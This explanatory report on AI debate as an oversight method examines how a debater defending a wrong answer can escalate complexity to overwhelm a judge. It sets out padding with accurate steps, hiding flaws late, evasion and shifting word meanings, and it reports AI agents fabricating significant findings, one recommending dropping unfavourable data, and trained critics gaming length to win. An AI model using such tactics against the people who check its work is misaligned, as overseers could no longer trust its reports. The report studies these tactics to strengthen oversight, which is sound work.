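# Escalating complexity in AI debate: explanations that outgrow the judge's ability to check them

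## Debate as an oversight method and what escalating complexity means

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot evaluate directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over the answer to a question in front of a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and developers can use the verdict to train the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that if one debater lied, an equally capable opponent would expose lies that the judge would miss alone.

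Escalating complexity is one way for a debater with a weak case to defeat that hope. The debater answers each challenge with more claims, steps or technical language until the judge can no longer check the argument.

### The supervision problem

In much of AI training, a person or a model rates the system's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works only while the rater can tell good work from bad. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's 2019 experiments with human debaters, compares the problem to hiring a physicist and paying for answers according to how good they look to a layperson. The physicist then has a reason to give lazy and incorrect answers. Training an AI system on ratings from raters who know less than it does can likewise teach it to give wrong answers that sound right.

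The volume of AI output also makes checking harder. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. The number of code changes per human reviewer roughly doubled, and reviewers looked less closely, increasingly approving changes without comment. The share of changes that the company later had to undo stayed flat, so these data show no sign that the typical change got worse.

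Data analysis shows the difficulty because a result can depend on dozens of small decisions that few readers will look at. Suppose a government asks an AI agent whether a training programme raised wages. There are 1,000 participants and a comparison group of 1,000 similar people who did not take part. The agent reports that participants now earn $2,200 a month on average, against $2,000 in the comparison group. To get the $2,200 figure, it excluded 100 participants with gaps in their payroll records. The gaps were there because these people had been out of work for most of the year, and they earned $200 a month on average. Including them lowers the participants' average to $2,000, and the gain disappears. An official with no training in statistics must decide whether to believe the report.

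The wage study is invented, but agents do make this kind of error. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a data-analysis agent at Meta had, in a number of sessions, recommended removing readings from unfavourable days when users wanted positive results. For *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported statistically significant results between 54% and 98% of the time, where a valid test would do so about 5% of the time. The request encouraged false findings, but a hurried researcher might make the same one, and the paper cites a survey from early 2026 in which 39% of economists said they regularly used coding agents.

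### The debate game

In the version that Irving and colleagues describe, the game has five parts:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, which is the other's chance of losing.

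"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of objections, without listing everything relevant to the choice, until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

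In training, the judge's verdict is converted into a numerical reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Google DeepMind in which a proposer offers a solution and a critic attacks it. The researchers ran the AI judge eight times on each debate. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the proposer, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. A single model played both roles and learned from both, a method known as self-play. After training, developers can ask the model a question and take its opening answer without running a debate.

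A short debate can settle a question that is far too large for the judge to work through alone. Irving and colleagues give an example in which the proposer states how many prime numbers there are below 2<sup>100</sup>. Checking every number would take more than 10<sup>30</sup> steps. The proposer therefore also states how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false as well, and the critic points to it. The proposer then splits that half in the same way. After about 100 splits, the two sides disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

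In complexity theory terms, an efficient judge who reads one argument can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. With a debate between perfect players, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than NP. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic always knows which half is false.

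The method has no such guarantee with real debaters and human judges. It rests instead on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a debater who lies is easy to beat, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical and say it may hold in some settings and fail in others. The claim is also about persuasion, because a refutation counts only if the particular judge can follow it. A liar can therefore gain by improving the lie or by making the refutation harder to follow.

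Their first experiment could not test the second possibility. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and argued over which digit it was, each revealing three pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them. But the debaters could not misreport a pixel, and three pixels each were too few to overwhelm the judge.

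### Consultancy as the comparison

A judge who does well after a debate might have done just as well after listening to one adviser. To find out what the opponent contributes, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced a comparison condition called consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. One adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions, but no opponent replies. The adviser has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues doubled the adviser's length limit so that judges saw as much argument per round as in a debate.

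The debaters and advisers were people, many of them competitive debaters, and the questions were about short stories that the judges had not read. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In about half of the consultancies where the judge was wrong, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

Michael and colleagues deliberately assigned the wrong answer half the time to model a worst case of training on human ratings, in which one system learns to please one person who cannot check it. But Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. In the wage study, the official who reads the report and puts follow-up questions to the agent that wrote it is in this position. That official may never hear about the 100 missing people, whereas the critic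 in a debate has every reason to mention them.

### Volume, depth and opacity

Suppose the official judges a debate in which one debater defends the report and the other attacks it. The defender is the dishonest debater, meaning only that it defends the incorrect answer. The honest debater opens with a good objection, that the report leaves out the participants who earned least.

A debater defending a claim can escalate by answering an objection with material that takes more effort to check than to produce. This works because every judge can verify only so many claims in the time or text available. In the 2019 experiments, Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to decide within ten minutes. A defender can exceed a judge's limit in three ways, which need different remedies.

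**Volume** means more claims side by side. The defender offers twelve further reasons to believe the report, such as that similar programmes worked elsewhere, employers were pleased, and participants under 30 did especially well. The best-known human precedent is the Gish gallop. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott (1994), in *Debates and the Globetrotters*, named it after the creationist Duane Gish, whose side in public debates would talk for 45 minutes or an hour and make far more false claims than a biologist could answer. One of Scott's examples is the claim that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould said the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. The claim takes one sentence, but a biologist answering it has to explain that Gould was discussing how fast evolution happens, not whether it happens, and that a famous scientist can be wrong anyway. Even after the biologist has dealt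 with several such claims, the audience is left thinking "Yeah, but..." about the next one. Scott's remedy was to take one topic at a time, with ten minutes for the opening, five for the rebuttal and two for a last reply.

Under a later definition, the galloper's information may be "accurate or not" as long as the opponent has no time to refute it. The NCSE, the science-education organisation that Scott once directed, repeated this definition in 2023.

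Competitive debating in the United States has a similar tactic called spreading (from "speed" and "reading"), in which debaters talk extremely fast to fit in more arguments than the other team can answer. It works because judges commonly penalise a team for leaving an argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues want AI debate to have the opposite rule, under which exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments is enough to win, however many others the opponent made. Each additional bad argument would then give the other side another chance to win.

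The rule is good, but it may not be enough by itself. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge will still believe a moving argument after seeing a weaker one presented with it refuted. The rule also suits some arguments better than others. If the twelve reasons are separate pieces of weak evidence, refuting one should barely change the judge's mind. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that the opponent can attack overconfidence.

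**Depth** means more layers beneath one claim. Here the defender stands by the exclusion, arguing that the agent left out the 100 records because records with gaps are unreliable. The defender says they are unreliable because they failed a validation check, that the check is sound because it follows the payroll agency's standard, and that the standard is sound because of how the agency tested it. A galloper can abandon any one claim and continue, but each step here depends on the next, so the judge has to keep the whole chain in mind. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory, such a judge can still be good enough, just as an amateur can referee Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the final score. They suspect that real people would make more mistakes. Giving the honest debater more time to speak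 would help against a gallop, but here it only makes the transcript longer.

**Opacity** means language or concepts that the judge does not understand, and even a single sentence can be opaque. The defender says that the excluded wages are "missing at random conditional on the observed covariates." This means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, those with low wages were no more likely to have gaps in their records. The claim is false because being out of work caused the gaps. But the official does not know what the sentence means, and spending another hour on it would not help much.

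Sometimes a judge can follow an argument without understanding all its terms. If both debaters agree that every A is a B and that every B is unique, a judge can conclude that every A is unique without knowing what an A is. Irving and colleagues use an example of this kind from category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, but concede that much expert reasoning does not reduce to such steps.

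### Honest complexity

If the judge always ruled against the debater who makes things complicated, the honest debater would sometimes lose. Suppose instead that the 100 records excluded from the wage study are corrupted copies of records already in the data. The agent was then right to drop them, and the defender is the honest debater. To show this, the defender may have to explain how the copies arose, how the agent recognised them and why their wage figures are meaningless. The critic can mislead the judge with one sentence, "The agent threw out 100 low earners."

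Barnes and Christiano ran into the same difficulty with debates on physics problems in *Debate update*. When they wrote out honest arguments as trees of sub-claims, two of the trees had around 30 claims each when less than half filled in. An error in any one of many claims could have undermined the conclusion. They suggest the difficulty arises partly because experts think with concepts that make an argument compact. A layperson does not have those concepts, so the expert must either ask for trust or spell everything out.

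A better test of a reply than its length is whether it helps resolve the original objection. In the prime-number debate, each reply narrows the disagreement until only one number is left to check. In the first version of the wage study, the honest debater's objection comes down to what the 100 people earned. Giving the figure, $200 a month, brings the dispute closer to something the official can verify, while a reply about the payroll agency's standards leaves the question open and adds several new things to check. The test is harder for the judge to apply, because an honest debater may also need to establish a background fact before its answer makes sense.

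A debater can escalate complexity without intending to confuse the judge, because a system trained to win will do more of whatever wins. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics with no word limit became long-winded and won almost every debate. Debaters arguing for the correct answer can escalate complexity too.

### Overwhelming the judge and overwhelming the opponent

In a Gish gallop, the opponent runs out of time to answer every claim, and the audience knows too little to fill in the missing replies. In AI debate, the judge may be unable to follow the arguments even when the opponent can keep up, because the debaters are about equally capable and both know far more than the judge.

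Often the honest debater knows exactly what is wrong with an argument but cannot get the judge to see it. Barnes and colleagues observed this in free-form debates between people. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case, and judges lost track of which objections had been answered. Smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate still could not decide reliably. Length limits can cause a similar problem, because the honest debater may know what is wrong with all twelve of the defender's reasons but have room to explain only two. In these cases the refutation exists, and a better format might get it across. The official in the wage study, for example, needs someone to make the defender account for the 100 missing people.

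The opponent may also be unable to understand the argument. The same experiments produced arguments too large for either debater to grasp, later called obfuscated arguments, in which the honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but cannot say which step is wrong. The critic in the prime-number example never has this problem, because with unlimited computing power it can always find the false half. A real critic might know that the wage result is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step among thousands of lines of code. A more patient judge would not help, because the critic has no specific step to point to.

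## Why extra detail helps the debater who is wrong

Suppose the official judging the wage study has time to check five steps of the agent's analysis, and the only wrong step is the one that drops 100 people. If the analysis has 10 steps and the official picks five at random, there is a 50% chance that the wrong step is among them. If it has 200 steps, the chance is 2.5%. The extra 190 steps make the error harder to find even if they are all true, because the official can still check only five.

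### The arithmetic of checking

A judge who makes k random checks on an argument of N steps finds a single flaw with probability k/N. With m flawed steps, the judge misses them all only if every check lands on one of the N − m sound steps. The chance of finding at least one flaw is therefore

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For long arguments this is close to 1 − (1 − m/N)<sup>k</sup>. The formula assumes that the judge recognises a flawed step on looking at it, which is generous.

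Passing a fixed number of checks raises the chance that an argument is sound, but by less the longer the argument is. Suppose a judge checks five steps at random in each of 2,000 arguments, half of them sound and half with one flawed step. Before the checks, each argument has a 50% chance of being sound. All 1,000 sound arguments pass. If the arguments have 10 steps, about 500 of the flawed ones pass too, so an argument that passes has a 1,000 in 1,500 chance of being sound, or 67%. If they have 200 steps, about 975 of the flawed ones pass, and the same five checks raise the chance to only 1,000 in 1,975, or 51%.

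| Steps in the argument | Flawed steps | Chance that five checks find a flaw | Belief after five passed checks, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 50 | 1 | 10% | 53% |
| 200 | 1 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 200 | 3 | 7% | 52% |
| 10 | 2 | 78% | 82% |
| 200 | 40 | 68% | 76% |

The last two rows show the limit of this strategy. If a fixed share of the steps is flawed, adding more steps also adds more flaws. With 20% of steps flawed, five checks find a flaw about 67% of the time, regardless of the argument's length. Padding helps only while flaws stay rare, so accurate steps make the best padding. The defender of the wage study could add accurate steps about how the agent matched names, converted dates and rounded wages, and a rule against false statements would not exclude them.

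The calculation also assumes that the judge picks steps at random. A judge who reads from the top and stops after five steps will miss a flaw at step 180. In *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets*, Fehr and Wu (2025) saw sellers exploit this habit in a laboratory market where products came with extra features and buyers paid for the time they spent looking. Sellers expected buyers to examine only about three features of a six-feature product, and they tended to list the worst features last. Checking at random would stop a debater from hiding a flaw by placing it late, but adding steps would still make the flaw harder to find.

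In a debate, a critic can help the judge search. Finding a single flaw among 200 steps takes about 100 random checks on average, and a critic who knows where it is can cut that to one. But the judge must rely on random checks again if the critic cannot find the flaw, or if settling the disputed step takes more checks than the judge has left. Suppose the critic points to the exclusion of the 100 people, and the defender justifies it with 50 statements about payroll records, one of them false. The official's five checks now have a 10% chance of finding the false statement, unless the critic can point it out too.

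### Why the judge cannot simply distrust length

Honest arguments contain mistakes too, and long ones contain more. If an honest argument has 100 independent steps and each is 99% reliable, the chance that every step is correct is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%. A judge who ruled against any argument with a flaw in it, helped by a critic who found every flaw, would rule against this honest debater 63% of the time. (If the mistakes tend to come together, say because they all stem from one misread column, more of the arguments will be free of them.)

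Spot checks do not separate the honest argument from a dishonest one. Five checks find a mistake in the honest argument 4.9% of the time, compared with 5% for a dishonest argument of the same length with one deliberate flaw. The dishonest debater's conclusion depends on the flawed step, while the honest debater's mistakes may not affect the conclusion. Whether they do depends on the sensitivity of the decomposition, meaning how easily a few wrong sub-claims can overturn the conclusion, and a judge who has seen five steps out of 100 cannot assess that.

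The judge also cannot refuse to hear long arguments, because the honest debater sometimes needs one. Irving and colleagues point out that a judge may have to understand probabilistic reasoning before a debater can combine several lines of evidence correctly, and they concede that it might be impossible to convince a judge that such methods are sound. Suppose the defender of the wage study cites three reports that wages rose, and all three used the same faulty payroll file. They should count as one piece of evidence. A judge who does not know this will count them as three without any explanation from the defender, so the honest debater has to explain why dependent evidence adds so little before the objection makes sense.

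### The cost of asserting and the cost of refuting

Answering a claim often takes far more effort than making it, as in the Gish gallop. The defender can say, "The payroll company changed its software that year, so the low wages are probably errors," without knowing whether it is true. To refute it, the honest debater may have to find out when the software changed, which records it affected and whether the low wages match tax returns.

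Suppose a claim takes 25 words, a refutation takes 125, and each debater has 500 words. One debater can make 20 claims, but the opponent can refute only four of them, leaving 16 unanswered. Doubling both word limits increases the number of unanswered claims to 32, so a longer debate makes the problem worse. Reading the refutations also uses up some of the judge's limited attention.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives a formal model of debate in which the debaters reveal facts about the world to a judge. In this model, the dishonest debater can stall by raising an unlikely problem for the honest answer. An equally unlikely fact resolves the problem, but the honest debater has to use a round to reveal it, and the dishonest debater can then raise another problem. In a harsher version, the honest debater needs several facts to explain away each problem, so answering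 a single objection takes several rounds. The judge may run "out of patience" and go with a surface impression of the topic.

The extra work does not always fall on the honest side, however. If the agent states that its analysis includes every participant, the critic can refute the statement by naming one who is missing, while proving it could take 1,000 checks. Claims that many conditions all hold are hard to prove but, when false, easy to refute. This helps an honest critic but hurts an honest proposer. In the same formal model, when the true answer depends on a long list of conditions, the honest debater has to reveal every one while the opponent merely avoids helping. So whether lies are harder to defend than to refute, as hoped, depends partly on which side has to prove a long list of conditions.

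### Whether complexity gives a weak case away

If dishonest debaters gain more from complexity than honest ones do, a complex argument is evidence of a weak case. Suppose 80% of dishonest arguments are long and 40% of honest ones are. A judge who starts out 50% confident that a debater is honest should lower that to 33% based on the argument's length alone.

Economists have a stronger version of this idea, known as unravelling. It applies to sellers who must tell the truth about the quality of their products but can do so clearly or obscurely. If quality ranges from 1 to 10, the seller with a 10 will speak clearly to avoid being mistaken for anyone worse. Buyers can then infer that an obscure seller has at most a 9, which gives the seller with a 9 a reason to speak clearly too. This continues down the scale until only the seller with a 1 is obscure, and buyers can infer that seller's quality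 as well.

*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) tested this prediction on 294 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 30 rounds, a computer paired people at random, one as sender and one as receiver. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and chose how many numbers, from 1 to 20, the receiver's report would contain. The computer then generated that many whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. A sender with a 3 could send the single number 3 or a table of 20 numbers whose sum was 3, but could not send anything false. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more when the guess was high. Both players knew this, and after each round they learned the secret number, the length of the report and the guess.

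If unravelling had worked, every sender with a number above 1 would have sent a simple report, but senders chose short reports, of five numbers or fewer, only 43% of the time. Those with a secret number from 1 to 3 chose long reports, of 15 numbers or more, 69% of the time, against 12% for those with a number from 8 to 10. A long report was therefore evidence of a low secret number. The secret number averaged 7.5 for reports of one number and 3.5 for reports of 20.

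Receivers did not discount the long reports enough. Faced with 20 numbers, they guessed 4.1 on average. As a result, senders with a secret number of 2 earned 71% more, measured from the lowest possible payoff, than they would have if receivers had worked out every number.

Most receivers could do the sums, and the median guess was right for every secret number. The average guess was too high for low numbers partly because a receiver who gets the sum wrong when the answer is 1 can only guess too high. Jin and colleagues built a statistical model to separate this effect from errors of judgement. A receiver who allowed properly for arithmetic mistakes, and for the fact that long reports usually meant low numbers, would have guessed middling numbers about 0.2 too low on average, but real receivers guessed them 0.1 too high.

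Most receivers had noticed what senders were doing. Asked after the game about reports of 16 to 20 numbers, they estimated that the secret number had averaged 2.5, when it was really 3.6, yet their guesses during play had averaged 4.2. Only 12.6% of people overestimated the number behind long reports when asked afterwards. Jin and colleagues put more weight on overconfidence as an explanation for the high guesses. Of the 160 people who took an arithmetic test after the game, 34% overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly. Someone who quickly adds up a long report and gets 7 ought to suspect a mistake, because senders with a 7 seldom write long reports. A person who is too sure of the sum will guess 7 anyway. When Jin and colleagues added the overconfidence measured in the test to their model, it matched the receivers' guesses much better. The evidence is indirect, since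 people stated their beliefs only afterwards and earned nothing for accuracy, but it suggests that warning judges about complexity would not be enough.

With experience, the average error on long reports fell only somewhat, from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten. Meanwhile, senders with the lowest number made their reports longer.

The later work considered here includes no direct replication, but Jin and colleagues describe a similar experiment by de Clippel and Rozen, in which senders could make receivers count red and blue balls to learn the answer. Most of those senders also obscured the answer when it suited them.

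The experiment resembles a consultancy more than a debate, because nobody argued against the sender. An opponent could have helped a great deal. If two debaters disagreed about the sum of 20 numbers, the halving method from the prime-number debate would lead the judge to a single disputed number after about five splits. The method works because a sum divides neatly into smaller sums, but it may not work for the defence of a statistical exclusion, which may not divide that way.

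### When honest senders need complexity too

In the Harvard experiment, a long report never gave the receiver information that a short one could not, so a judge could safely have treated length as a bad sign. When good cases sometimes need complexity too, length is weaker evidence of a bad case, and it can even be evidence of a good one.

Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, studied US companies' quarterly reports from 1994 to 2019 and sorted them by how the share price moved when the company announced its results. Companies with very good or very bad news wrote slightly more complex reports than companies in the middle. In their model, a manager with excellent news adds technical detail so that expert investors can see how good it is, while a manager with terrible news adds irrelevant detail to hide it. Only the experts can tell the two apart. The model always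 has a possible outcome in which investors, on average, react badly to a simple report and well to a complex one.

That result depends on the model's assumptions. *Managers' Choice of Disclosure Complexity* (2023) presents a simplified version of the model in which a simple report is always good news. A judge would therefore need to know a lot about the debaters and their incentives before concluding anything from complexity alone.

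Complexity can also carry no information. Perez-Richet and Prady (2012), in *Complicating to Persuade?*, assume that a sender with a bad product can easily copy the style of a sender with a good one. Both then choose the same complexity, so the receiver learns nothing from it and has to decide how much effort to spend on understanding the report. If the receiver leans towards acceptance before reading, even the good sender may prefer to be obscure, because a receiver who understands less demands less evidence. If the receiver leans towards rejection, the good sender simplifies, and the bad sender has to simplify too.

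*Strategic Obfuscation* (Linhares and Monte, 2025) reaches a similar result with a model in which a seller decides how hard a product is to check before either side knows whether it is good. The seller's choice therefore reveals nothing about quality and affects only how hard checking is. Suppose a buyer gains $20 from a good product and loses $10 on a bad one. The buyer should buy if the chance that it is good is above one third. If the buyer already thinks it is, the seller does best by making further checking too hard to attempt. Otherwise, the seller has to let the buyer learn something, though sometimes not everything.

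Competition might discourage this extra detail. *Pricing and obfuscation with complexity averse consumers* (Edwards, 2018) models two competing firms. Some of the buyers who cannot understand the prices choose the simpler firm, and if enough of them do, both firms keep their prices simple. For example, if 80% of buyers understand the prices when both firms are clear and 60% do when only one is, half of the confused buyers must favour the simpler firm for both to stay simple. An AI judge could presumably always favour the simpler argument when confused. But that argument may be wrong, whereas Edwards's buyers lose no quality by choosing the simpler firm, because both firms sell the same product.

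Fehr and Wu's market experiment shows that buyers are less likely to distrust complexity when it can be useful. When extra features added nothing to a product's value, buyers in half of the markets came to avoid complex products and sellers stopped offering them, while complexity stayed high in the other half. When the extra features were worth more than they cost to provide, complex products were typically better, so buyers had little reason to avoid them. Sellers continued to overcharge for features that buyers had not examined, and kept about a third of the gains from trade.

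A judge could instead reject whatever it cannot check, which would remove the advantage that Perez-Richet and Prady describe. A buyer can follow this rule easily, because a buyer can always decline to buy. But in a debate, ruling against one side means ruling for the other. If the official rejects any report too complicated to verify, the defender has a strong incentive to be clear, but a critic attacking a sound report has an equally strong incentive to make it look complicated.

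## How a false claim grows when it is challenged

When a critic challenges a false claim, the debater defending it can concede, evade the question or add supporting statements. In the wage study, conceding ends the debate, because the programme's gain disappears once the 100 missing people are back in the data. Evading leaves the claim undefended. Adding supporting statements defends the claim, but the critic can challenge each of those statements too.

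### One exchange, round by round

In the version of the study where the 100 people had been out of work and their low wages were real, the critic has objected that the report leaves these people out, and the defender has replied that records with gaps are unreliable. This leaves one open claim, meaning a claim that the defender relies on and the official has not settled. In each of the next three rounds, the critic challenges one open claim, the defender replaces it with three new ones, and the official has time to check one.

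| Round | The critic's challenge | The defender's new claims | What the official confirms | Open claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gaps are there because these people had no job. That does not make the records wrong. | All 100 records failed the payroll agency's validation check. Most records that fail it contain wrong wages. The agent ran the check before looking at anyone's wages. | The 100 records failed the check. | 2 |
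| 2 | Any record with a missing month fails the check, even if the wages in it are right. | The payroll company changed its software that spring. The change deleted months of pay for people who were in work. It hit small employers hardest, and many participants worked for them. | The company changed its software. | 3 |
| 3 | Deleted pay would still appear on tax returns, and hardly any of the 100 people filed one. | People with very low incomes do not have to file. The 100 people's incomes were too low to file. A statistical correction for the missing months puts the gain at $190 a month. | People with very low incomes do not have to file. | 4 |

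The three claims the official confirmed are true, but none shows that the 100 people had jobs. The official may still trust the defender more after three successful checks. Meanwhile, the dispute has moved from what 100 people earned, which is one number, to software, tax rules and a statistical correction.

The extra layers also create a risk for the defender. In round 2, the defender said that the 100 people had jobs and the software deleted their pay. In round 3, the defender said that their incomes were too low to require a tax return. Someone earning a normal wage would have had to file, so the two claims conflict. The critic can point this out in round 4 without any new evidence, and the official can confirm it by rereading two sentences. A more careful defender would have kept the round 3 reply vague.

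### Counting the open claims

A simple model shows when this kind of exchange gets out of hand. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to real debates. In each round, the critic challenges c open claims, the defender replaces each of them with b new ones, and the judge settles s claims. The round removes c claims, adds cb and then removes s, so the number of open claims changes by

c(b − 1) − s.

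In the exchange above, c = 1, b = 3 and s = 1, so the number of open claims rises by one each round. The next table starts with four open claims and a judge who settles three per round.

| Claims challenged per round (c) | New claims for each one (b) | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
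| 3 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 22 |

The number of open claims stays level when b = 1 + s/c, where b is the number of claims in each answer, s is the number of claims the judge settles per round, and c is the number of challenges per round. With two challenges and three settled claims per round, the threshold is 2.5. Open claims therefore build up faster than the judge can settle them if the defender answers each challenge with three or more claims, but not if the defender answers with two.

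A faster judge raises the threshold, but a critic who makes more challenges lowers it, because each challenge lets the defender add b more claims. If the defender gives four claims for every one challenged, a critic who challenges three claims per round leaves the judge with 22 open claims after three rounds, while a critic who challenges one per round leaves four. This favours critics who follow a single line of objection, as in the holiday debate that Irving and colleagues describe.

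The model measures the judge's workload and does not predict who wins. It treats all claims as equally important, but an official who learns what the 100 people earned can decide the debate while a dozen other claims remain unresolved. It also assumes that the defender can keep producing claims at the same rate indefinitely.

Several things stop the growth. The debate may run out of rounds. A word limit caps the number of new claims. If each claim takes 25 words and each turn allows 100, the defender can add only four per round, or two for each of two challenges, and the number of open claims falls. The critic may catch a contradiction, or the argument may reach a decisive fact that the judge can check. Otherwise the judge eventually stops checking and goes by general impressions.

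### Evasion in debates between people

Evading a challenge adds fewer claims than a new layer of support does, but it uses up a round. Evasion works when the judge loses track of the question, as judges often did in the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran.

In one debate, about whether the water level changes when floating ice melts, the honest debater asked whether the level would still stay the same if the ice froze unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant, suggested one possible meaning, and then asked the honest debater about an apparent inconsistency in the honest answer. According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater was stalling and trying to take control of the conversation. If the honest debater answers the new question, the original one gets dropped, but if they refuse, they look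 evasive too.

In debates like this, each side often repeated slightly different versions of the most compelling part of its case instead of narrowing the debate to a point of disagreement. The equivalent in the wage study would be a defender who answers every question about the 100 people by asking why similar programmes raised wages elsewhere.

Dishonest debaters also did well when they decided how to approach the problem. They would break it down in a misleading way and then make claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such an argument than when they presented their own case. The defender of the wage study uses the same tactic by treating the dispute as being about data quality. The records do have gaps, they did fail the check, and the software did change. The honest debater can accept all of this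 and still say that the question is who was out of work.

Another tactic was to change the meaning of a word. A debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, defending each claim with whichever meaning of X suits it, although no single meaning makes both claims true. In another of the physics debates, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floated in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the side. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this does not make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase.

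"Unreliable" shifts meaning in the same way in the wage study. It can mean that the 100 records are incomplete, which is true but no reason to drop them, or that they contain wrong wages, which would be true only if the software story were true. An honest debater can explain the difference, but Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably within a small character limit. A judge cannot simply penalise ambiguity either, because honest debaters are also ambiguous when they have little space. A tight word limit may therefore reduce the number of claims but make each one easier to reinterpret.

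These findings are observations by a small team trying to improve its own rules, so there are no figures for how often each tactic appeared or succeeded. The team responded with structured formats and a form of cross-examination, which this report covers later with other debate rules.

### Which details people add

A defender who does add support has to choose between details the judge could check and details the judge couldn't. Research on lie detection offers some evidence about which people choose. In 2014, the psychologists Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher proposed the verifiability approach, which starts from a dilemma for liars. A detailed story sounds more truthful, but an investigator may check the details. Liars can get around this by giving details that nobody can check. For example, a suspect might describe being startled by a rabbit in the park but not mention paying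 by card at a café.

The approach predicts that truth tellers will give more checkable details than liars and fewer uncheckable ones. The evidence supports only the prediction about checkable details.

In *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021) repeated one of the original experiments with 72 people in Amsterdam. Some spent 15 minutes on ordinary activities around the campus, while the others stole and copied an exam. After a warning that the interviewer would look for checkable details, everyone wrote a statement claiming to have done ordinary things. Truth tellers gave an average of 7.2 checkable details and liars gave 3.8. But liars also gave fewer uncheckable details, 13.8 against 17.6, although that difference could have been chance.

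Psychologists often express such gaps as an effect size called d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. For checkable details, the effect was 0.50 in Amsterdam, less than half the 1.14 in the original experiment. With an effect of 0.5, a randomly chosen truth teller scores higher than a randomly chosen liar about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Counting all details, checkable or not, separated truth tellers from liars better, with an effect of 0.80.

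Two reviews of the wider literature found that liars give fewer checkable details than truth-tellers. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) combined 28 comparisons and found an effect of 0.49, with no evidence that liars give more uncheckable details. *The Verifiability Approach*, by Palena, Caso and colleagues, combined 20 comparisons with 1,532 people and found a similar effect of 0.42. In the first review, the effect was smaller when people had an incentive to appear credible, as debaters always do.

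There are also doubts about the studies themselves. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, point out that most had too few participants, that the inventors of the approach co-authored many of those with the largest effects, and that nobody had shown that the approach works outside the laboratory. In Amsterdam, fewer than half of the participants thought anyone was likely to check their details.

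Liars in these experiments mostly say less, partly because they want to keep their stories simple. This seems to contradict the idea that dishonest debaters escalate complexity. *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which liars had to lie only about why they had carried out a mission. The interviewer asked only what they had done, so they could answer every question truthfully, but they still gave fewer details than truth tellers. In *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars*, people who considered themselves good liars were more likely than poor liars to report keeping their statements simple, hiding lies among truthful information and giving details that nobody can verify.

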